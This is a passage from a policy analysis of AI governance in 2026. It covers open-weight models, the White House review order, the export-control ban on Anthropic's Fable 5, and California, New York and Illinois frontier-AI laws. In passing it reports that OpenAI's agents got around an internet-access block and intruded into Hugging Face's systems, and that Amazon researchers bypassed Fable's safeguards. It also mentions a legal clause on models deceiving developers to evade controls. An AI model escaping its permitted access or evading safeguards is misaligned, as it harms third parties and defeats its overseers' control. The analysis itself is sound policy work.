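GLM-5.2 was useful because it did not refuse requests, a trait that SaferAI counted against it. The episode is only a partial argument for open models. A closed provider could have avoided the refusals by approving Hugging Face's security team in advance, as OpenAI now does for selected customers of its hacking models. Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company, which only a model on the victim's own computers avoids. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it wrote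 that the experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted ones. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack.

### Resilience or limits on access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against limiting access in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in a few hands, with resilience, which tries to help society withstand misuse. Nonproliferation works only if every developer who can train such a model complies, and the number of these developers grows as training gets cheaper. Enforcing it would also concentrate power in a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model would then affect everyone who relied on it.

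Their other main argument is that a model often lacks the context needed to determine whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email can be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. They therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as in email filters, browsers and operating systems.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, reads the appeal as an admission that governments can no longer keep the AI abilities used in such attacks from malicious users, and agrees. Hugging Face's trouble with the commercial models and the short gap between open and closed models both fit this argument well.

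Resilience is difficult because attackers can exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. It did so for six releases, after the fixes had become public but before users received the update. Repairing flaws is the standard defence, but in these cases the published repairs revealed where the flaws were. Mozilla could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and releasing the update, but many organisations are slow to install updates.

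People can favour limits without believing that limits last forever. A government can lift a delay but cannot undo a release, so Collingridge's advice supports delaying. A delay also gives defenders time to build resilience.

The dispute is therefore partly about how long defences take to build compared with the delay a limit can provide. In software, a few months can be enough to repair the most important weaknesses, so a short delay is useful and resilience can provide most of the remaining protection. In biology, new vaccines and better disease surveillance may take years. A delay of three to seven months would be far too short, and a limit would have to cover open-weight developers in every country that has them. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that this is hard to achieve, but that doesn't mean resilience would be ready in time.

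### What governments require before publication

No government appears, as of December 2026, to require a developer to get permission before publishing weights.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the publication of model weights. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and follow a copyright policy. The Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from much of the technical paperwork, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

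The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Epoch AI estimates that eight leading open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 were trained with $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ to $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, all below the threshold. Its estimate for OpenAI's closed GPT-5 is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$. Larger models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro may exceed the threshold, and the European Commission can also classify a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this doesn't remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

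American federal policy has mostly exempted open weights. An export rule of January 2025 would have required licences to send the most advanced closed weights abroad, but it exempted published ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The White House's voluntary framework for new models also leaves out open models, according to The Next Web. California's Senate Bill 53 covers both open and closed models, but only those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold.

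Developers set some of the strictest conditions themselves. According to Lambert, the licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion, and the licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement for large businesses that sell access to the model. Courts have tested few of these terms, and a licence is unlikely to stop someone who plans to commit a crime with the model.

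## The White House and new AI models, May and June 2026

In 2026 the United States government began to use its regulatory power over closed models, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking for general release. Until then, President Donald Trump had mostly left AI companies alone. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results.

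| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 April | White House officials meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about wider access to Mythos |
| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing of an order on voluntary review of new models |
| 2 June | Trump signs a version with a shorter review |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both for everyone |
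| 30 June | The department lifts the ban |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The voluntary review took the government six to nine weeks from Anthropic's announcement in April, while the ban came about a day after the phone call that seems to have prompted it.

### The order that Trump called off

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it needs no vote in Congress. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the leaked draft of the May order. Most of it concerned the government's own defences, such as securing federal networks, hiring cybersecurity staff and setting up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws. Only one section dealt with new models. A developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking ability passed a secret threshold set by the National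 Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence. If it was, the developer could give the government up to 90 days of access before release. This was voluntary, and the section explicitly did not authorise any compulsory licence.

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. Trump called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of the guests were already flying to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

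David Sacks played a part, according to all the accounts. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), he attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He then called Trump on Thursday morning without telling White House staff.

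Reports conflict on whether Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI models, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, spoke to Trump early enough to influence his decision not to sign the order. The Washington Post, as summarised in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, cited three people who said that both men contacted Trump in the hours before the ceremony. Musk replied that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg's call, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but one of its sources gave a simpler reason for the decision: Trump "just hates regulation". The calls may have mattered mainly because the president was already inclined to agree.

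Zuckerberg, at least, still had direct access to Trump. He reportedly told the president in a later private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the September industry accord partly to Zuckerberg.

### Support from two companies and most Republican voters

Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the order. It would have changed little for them, since leading developers already gave their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, before release. A formal scheme might also have drawn in competitors. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that a company that takes part in a voluntary review releases its models later than one that stays out. Voluntary review therefore puts cooperating companies at a disadvantage unless all companies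 take part.

Each side could accuse the other of regulatory capture. Sacks had accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that suited it. Critics of the cancellation could point to two billionaires with their own AI companies who had influence with the president. The events of 21 May look more like a few people using personal access to overrule other companies and many officials than like an industry capturing its regulator.

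Officials were divided. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to run the tests. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested a system like the one for approving new medicines, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters. It found that 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, so it had an interest in the result. *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also favours AI safeguards, surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May and found that 77% supported testing and 13% opposed it. Support was probably higher because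 respondents heard that Trump was considering the plan and had just been asked about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI.

Even if these polls overstate support by 20 percentage points, most Republican voters agreed with testing. But polls of this kind don't measure how much voters care, and a president can ignore a majority that approves of testing but rarely thinks about it. On 18 May, Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported a stronger sign of commitment, a letter from more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon. They wanted the government to approve the most powerful models as well as test them, which went well beyond the order.

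### What changed in twelve days

On 2 June Trump signed the order in private. The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is very close to the draft.

| | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
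| Threshold for a covered model | Set by the NSA, classified | Set by the NSA, classified |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through that institute |
| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers the shorter review the only substantive difference. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day review. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change a "minor win" for Sacks but thought he had lost overall, because Trump had signed practically the same document. If the calls of 21 May caused the cancellation, they gave the order's opponents a 12-day delay and a review 60 days shorter.

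The shorter review makes the scheme easier to run. Neil Chilson, an AI policy specialist whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day review would mean reviewing six models at once, a 30-day review two, and a 14-day review about one. CAISI has few resources, so six might have overwhelmed it. The 30 days end when a developer shares the model with "trusted partners", such as security firms, so the public may still wait longer.

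Both versions also had a large gap, since they addressed hacking ability in models about to be released but not how companies test their models internally. On 26 May, between the cancellation and the signing, OpenAI's agents got around the company's block on internet access. Even a full 90-day review of finished models would not have applied to them.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The next day Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Mint, *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world's best AI model*). According to Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the administration by Thursday that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

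At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The ban also applied to Anthropic employees who were not American citizens. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

The letter relied on the law that controls exports of sensitive goods. Under that law, letting a foreigner inside the United States use a controlled product can count as exporting it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the likely basis as the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such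 letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers in China, but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

The government took weeks to agree on a voluntary scheme but could ban a model overnight because one department could issue the ban by letter under an existing law. Congress did not have to vote, and officials did not have to publish their reasons or consult anyone outside government. The voluntary scheme needed agreement among several departments, the White House staff and the president, and companies commented on the drafts. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a count of more than 60 laws that empower the president in the name of national security.

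Politics probably mattered too, because a general rule antagonizes every developer, while the letter affected one company that already had enemies in the administration. But the power did not cover American citizens, and it worked as a full ban only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. The power would also have been useless against a foreign developer such as Z.ai, since the Commerce Department had no American company to write to about GLM-5.3.

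Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. In the week before the ban ended, officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then lifted the controls, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the ban if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

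### Did voluntary review become licensing?

Sacks argued that a review the government called voluntary would work like a licence. He said companies would not dare to release a model without clearance, even small updates might be delayed, and a future president could make the system compulsory. Officials replied that the scheme did not cover minor updates and that Trump's order would not bind a future president anyway.

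The second reply is a good one, because a president who wants compulsory review can write a new order whether or not an old one exists, just as Trump revoked Biden's. But a working system would make that easier, since the staff, the secret threshold and the companies' habit of submitting models would already be in place. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become expected practice, and that a company that stays out may face informal pressure. It was reasonable for Sacks to worry about this.

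Ten days after the signing, the government imposed a compulsory restriction outside the order. The order's clause ruling out licensing applies only to its section on new models. Elsewhere, the order preserves every power the law already gives to departments and states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so the clause never restricted the Commerce Department. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official whom Schneider interviewed, concluded that the restriction showed the voluntary regime was mandatory in practice. Companies now know what may happen if they do not cooperate. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), a senior Pentagon official makes the same point approvingly.

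Refusing to sign the order would not have prevented any of this. The export law dates from 2018, and by May the White House had already stopped Anthropic, without an order, from giving more companies access to Mythos. Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that abandoning the order would leave the government making demands through back channels, with no stable rules. By late June some executives had come to a similar view. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people at leading developers considered the improvised system more damaging than anything Biden had proposed.

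Even a signed and working review might not have prevented the ban. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, AISI and private organisations, which together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a way past them. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that nobody can trick. If so, a review needs rules for what happens after someone finds a weakness, including how serious the weakness must be before a model comes off the market. Neither version of the order contained such rules.

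### The race with China

Trump himself gave China as the reason for the cancellation. The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither acted selfishly.

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain their AI developers or to race. A country that races alone gains a lead worth $v$, and the other country loses the same amount. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing also makes AI less safe, so each country that races inflicts an expected harm $d$ on both, because accidents and stolen models cross borders. If China restrains its developers, racing earns the United States $v - d$ instead of 0. If China races, racing earns it $-2d$ instead of $-v - d$. In both cases racing is better by

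$$v - d.$$

The table sets $d$ at 2 and gives the American result first. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **A lead is worth 5** | | |
| United States restrains | 0, 0 | −7, 3 |
| United States races | 3, −7 | −4, −4 |
| **A lead is worth 1** | | |
| United States restrains | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| United States races | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

When a lead is worth 5, each country does better by racing, but both end up at −4 instead of 0. As Sacks argues, it would be a mistake for the United States to hold back alone. The remedy is an agreement that lets each side check the other's compliance. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the AI law research institute LawAI, argues for slowing down and proposes using trade to get China to keep the same pace.

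When a lead is worth only 1, the dilemma disappears, because racing makes the United States worse off even if China races. The United States should then restrain its developers without waiting for a deal. A lead might be worth this little if the leader cannot control its own systems, thieves can steal the weights, or competitors catch up within months. The intrusions of July 2026 are some evidence for a higher $d$. Someone who thinks the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the other militarily will put $v$ far above any plausible $d$. Much of the dispute about racing is about the values of $v$ and $d$, which nobody knows.

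One important effect missing from the model is that a lead can itself reduce the harm. McGuire argues that good rules take time to write, and that a country far ahead has time to write them carefully. He would protect the lead by restricting the chips that China can buy, not by skipping tests at home.

The May order was a very small restraint. Holding every model back for the full 90 days would have used up three months of the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones, the best of which are Chinese. That lead is four months, according to Epoch AI. The signed version uses up at most one month. Even one month overstates the lost lead, because a review delays release but not research. A company can keep training its next model and use the current one internally while officials test it, though it loses some revenue and customer feedback.

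The administration also applied the race argument inconsistently. It favoured selling advanced chips to China, and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, complained about this after the administration had banned British users from the best American models. The June ban probably helped Chinese developers more than the order would have. It took the strongest publicly available American model away from everyone, and Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, expected it to persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China.

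### Security or punishment?

People who follow AI policy disagreed about why the government had singled out Anthropic. The company and the administration had been fighting since the winter. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

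The argument that the government was punishing Anthropic rests mainly on unequal treatment. Tests by OpenAI and AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking as Mythos, but the government had examined GPT-5.5's release much less closely. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the reported method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, said the information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

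There is also evidence for the security explanation. Mythos was, by its maker's account, a new kind of hacking tool. In late June OpenAI, which had no such feud with the administration, limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had no reason to ask for this. Lutnick's published conditions for lifting the ban concerned security and did not mention the dispute over weapons and surveillance. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a senior White House official told Politico the ban was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Neither side has published the letter.

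A third explanation is that Anthropic was partly responsible. The company had described Mythos as too dangerous to release and had advertised the safeguards that kept Fable's users from its full abilities. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a weapon. This explanation fits the order of events, since a report that someone had bypassed those safeguards was bound to alarm officials who had taken the company's warnings seriously.

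Security concerns probably explain why the government acted that week, and the feud explains why it acted so harshly. The government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, but sent Anthropic an order three days after its launch. Timing may explain part of this difference, because officials had more options before a launch than after it. The letter would partly settle the question if it showed what officials believed the method could do.

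### The government as a customer

The government restricted Mythos but also wanted access to it. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, the White House held what it called a "productive and constructive" meeting with Amodei. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration was seeking wider access to the model.

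The June order serves the same aim. It lets the government examine a model for danger, which also gives the government the model before anyone else outside the company has it. Officials then help choose which partners get it next. The order also directs agencies to help federal offices, states, hospitals and banks use covered models for their defence. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the overall policy as unrestricted use for the government and restricted access for everyone abroad.

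Officials have mixed motives because the government, as a customer, wants better models soon but, as a regulator, sometimes has to delay them. The NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered, but it also spies on foreign computer networks, and a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable for that work. No public evidence shows that this has distorted a decision, but the threshold is secret, so nobody outside government could tell if it had.

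As a customer, the government has influence over AI companies that it lacks over other industries, because it can offer or withdraw contracts, and it did both in 2026. But its dependence on the companies limits how far it can go. An administration that relies on a model to protect its own networks would struggle to keep that model offline for long, which may be one reason American security firms regained access to Mythos 5 before the general public regained Fable 5. Even so, in October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who praised export controls, ruled out Anthropic's return as a Pentagon supplier.

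### Presidential regulation

Two law professors, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, had described this way of governing a year earlier in *Presidential Regulation* (2025). Presidential regulation, as they use the term, is when a president uses his own powers to regulate the economy in ways that Congress did not explicitly plan. The power belongs to the president rather than an agency, courts review it less strictly, and it avoids most of the procedures that slow agencies down, such as publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments. Biden used it as well, for instance when he invoked a law on defence production to regulate AI.

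Meyer and Sitaraman give four reasons for its growth. Congress is deadlocked, lawyers on the right and the left have come to favour a stronger president, and the Supreme Court has made ambitious agency rules harder to defend. Courts also defer to presidents on foreign affairs, and almost any part of the economy now has some foreign connection. They conclude that the result is "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or ordinary rules.

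*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies this criticism to the June restrictions. The criticism does not fit exactly, because the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic under a power that Congress gave it, but all three faults are easy to see. The government published neither the letter nor its threshold for covered models. Anthropic had no hearing before it had to act, and officials negotiated the end of the ban in private, which left other companies with no guide to what the government expects. Policy was also unstable, as the administration cancelled an order, signed it, banned a model and lifted the ban within 41 days.

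The cancellation also illustrates their point that such a president "decides which outside interest groups to consult", quoted in Richard Murphy's review for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. On 21 May the president consulted Sacks, and possibly Musk and Zuckerberg. Voters who favoured testing and the two companies that supported the order had no comparable way to reach him.

The best defence of presidential regulation is speed. If a model could help criminals attack hospitals, a government that had to wait for Congress would probably act only after open-weight models could do the same. A quick decision is also easy to reverse. The ban on Fable 5 ended in 18 days, whereas a bad statute can last for decades, so a defender could cite Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct later. The president is also elected, unlike the staff of an expert agency.

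Meyer and Sitaraman reject the last argument. Passing a law requires compromise among representatives from the whole country, and agencies have to hear the people whom a rule affects, but a president acting alone has to do neither. The argument from speed is stronger, but it justifies only emergency powers to stop a model for a few weeks while the government finds out what is wrong. It does not explain why the ordinary rules should also depend on the president's mood, or why the government should keep its reasons secret after the emergency has passed. Reversibility has benefits, but it also makes planning difficult because a company cannot plan around a rule that may change next month.

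Several critics therefore want Congress to let the government keep acting quickly, but within limits. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Under the Atlantic Council's more specific proposal, CAISI would assess the models, and the Commerce Department could restrict one only on the basis of CAISI's written finding. In an emergency, the government would have to describe in writing the broad, continuing harm it had found and send this to Congress within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the government had new evidence.

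The time limit would not have shortened the 18-day ban. The written finding might have prevented it, since the government has published no evidence that anyone used the method to cause harm. But under a stricter standard, officials might have to wait for damage before they could act. Companies also have a reason to disclose less to CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a ban, so the Atlantic Council wants thresholds for review that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

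## State laws in the US and the attempts to override them

The ban on Fable 5 ended after 18 days and left no rule in place. The lasting American rules on frontier models come from state legislatures, which began debating them in 2024. California's first attempt was stricter than any law a state has enacted since.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers, before training such a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that included tests. If there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training and testing. Critical harm meant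 mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave.

An outside auditor had to check compliance every year from 2026, and developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model had to identify their customers. Developers judged the risk themselves and didn't need official approval to release a model, but the state's attorney general could sue them if they broke the law.

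OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so even trivial uses of a large one would face strict standards. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence. The same day, he announced that he had enlisted experts to help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

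Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Like the bill he had vetoed, it covers only models above $10^{26}$ operations and ignores how people use them, so his main objections to that bill also apply to the law he signed. In his defense, one can point out that gaps in coverage matter less in a law that mostly gathers information than in one meant to prevent disasters, and that the experts had reported in the meantime. But the biggest difference between the two texts is how much they require of the companies. Newsom began the argument in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

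Senator Wiener's office replied to the veto that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### What the later laws kept

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 also makes it an offence for a company to break its own framework, so promises that used to be voluntary are now partly binding. A company may still change its framework, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

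New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after the legislature agreed to change it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 cut the maximum fines to a tenth, or $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that under the amended law developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules.

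Illinois brought back the outside audit in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 after the state's House passed it unanimously. OpenAI endorsed the act, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

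| Duty in the vetoed SB 1047 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Yearly outside audit | Lost | Lost | Returned, from 2028 |
| Publish a safety plan | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Weakened to 15 days | Returned | Returned |
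| Fines of 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine always exceeded $10 million. SB 53's maximum fine is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, which is too little to deter a company that expects a release to be profitable. Bad publicity or a lawsuit may deter it more.

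The audits have drawn the most criticism. TechNet, a group of technology executives, told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection has some merit, since nobody has yet agreed on what a safety audit should measure. Another problem is that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Illinois has until January 2028 to settle such questions, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Under SB 1047, audits would have begun two years earlier. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon take a related approach by designating and overseeing independent organisations that verify AI risks.

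The definition of an incident also changed. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, so that clause probably didn't require OpenAI to tell California. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

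SB 1047 would have required developers to report a critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. They would have had 72 hours from when they had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. California's attorney general could have argued that OpenAI had good reason on 27 June, when its on-call staff recognised that agents had found a way into other parts of its network, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI could have replied that nothing yet pointed to a critical harm. A report would also have achieved little unless state officials had known what to do with it.

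### From a ten-year moratorium to a federal floor

Congress can override particular state laws or bar states from legislating on a subject at all. A federal rule can set a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place. The AI industry has mostly asked for a ceiling.

| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
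| 11 December 2025 | An executive order against "onerous" state laws | In force |
| 20 March 2026 | A White House outline for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
| 4 June 2026 | A draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with three years of preemption | Succeeded by a narrower bill |
| 1 July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override some state AI laws | Still a proposal |
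| 23 July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill | Trahan is rewriting it |

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the power to override state legislation.

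EPIC may well be right, but legislators don't always wait for a court to decide. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits were not the only reason.

In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a law much like California's. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still won a Republican primary in June, defeating a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%.

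Congress came closest to a compromise in June 2026, with a 269-page draft by Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required safety frameworks much like California's, with fines of up to $1 million a day. A month-long violation could have cost $30 million, far more than under any state law. In return, states could not have regulated the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated their use. Critics included 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, who expected the industry to use the limit on states to challenge other state laws in court.

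The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, is narrower. It would stop states from adding duties in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But those areas are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not agreed to the change and that Trahan may go ahead without him in the new Congress.

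Congress passed no preemption law in the 17 months after the Senate vote, while three states enacted frontier AI laws within about nine months of one another.

### Would one national rule be better?

The case for a single federal rule is stronger than its association with the industry suggests. A company can't easily sell one version of a model in Illinois and another in Indiana, so the state with the strictest law sets the rule for the whole country. About 80% of Americans live outside California, New York and Illinois and have no vote in those legislatures. The federal government also has testers and classified intelligence that no state can match, and an AI disaster would not stop at a state border. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

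Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned in December that small businesses suffer most from inconsistent state rules and may withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also cites CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This estimate deserves little weight because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. It therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

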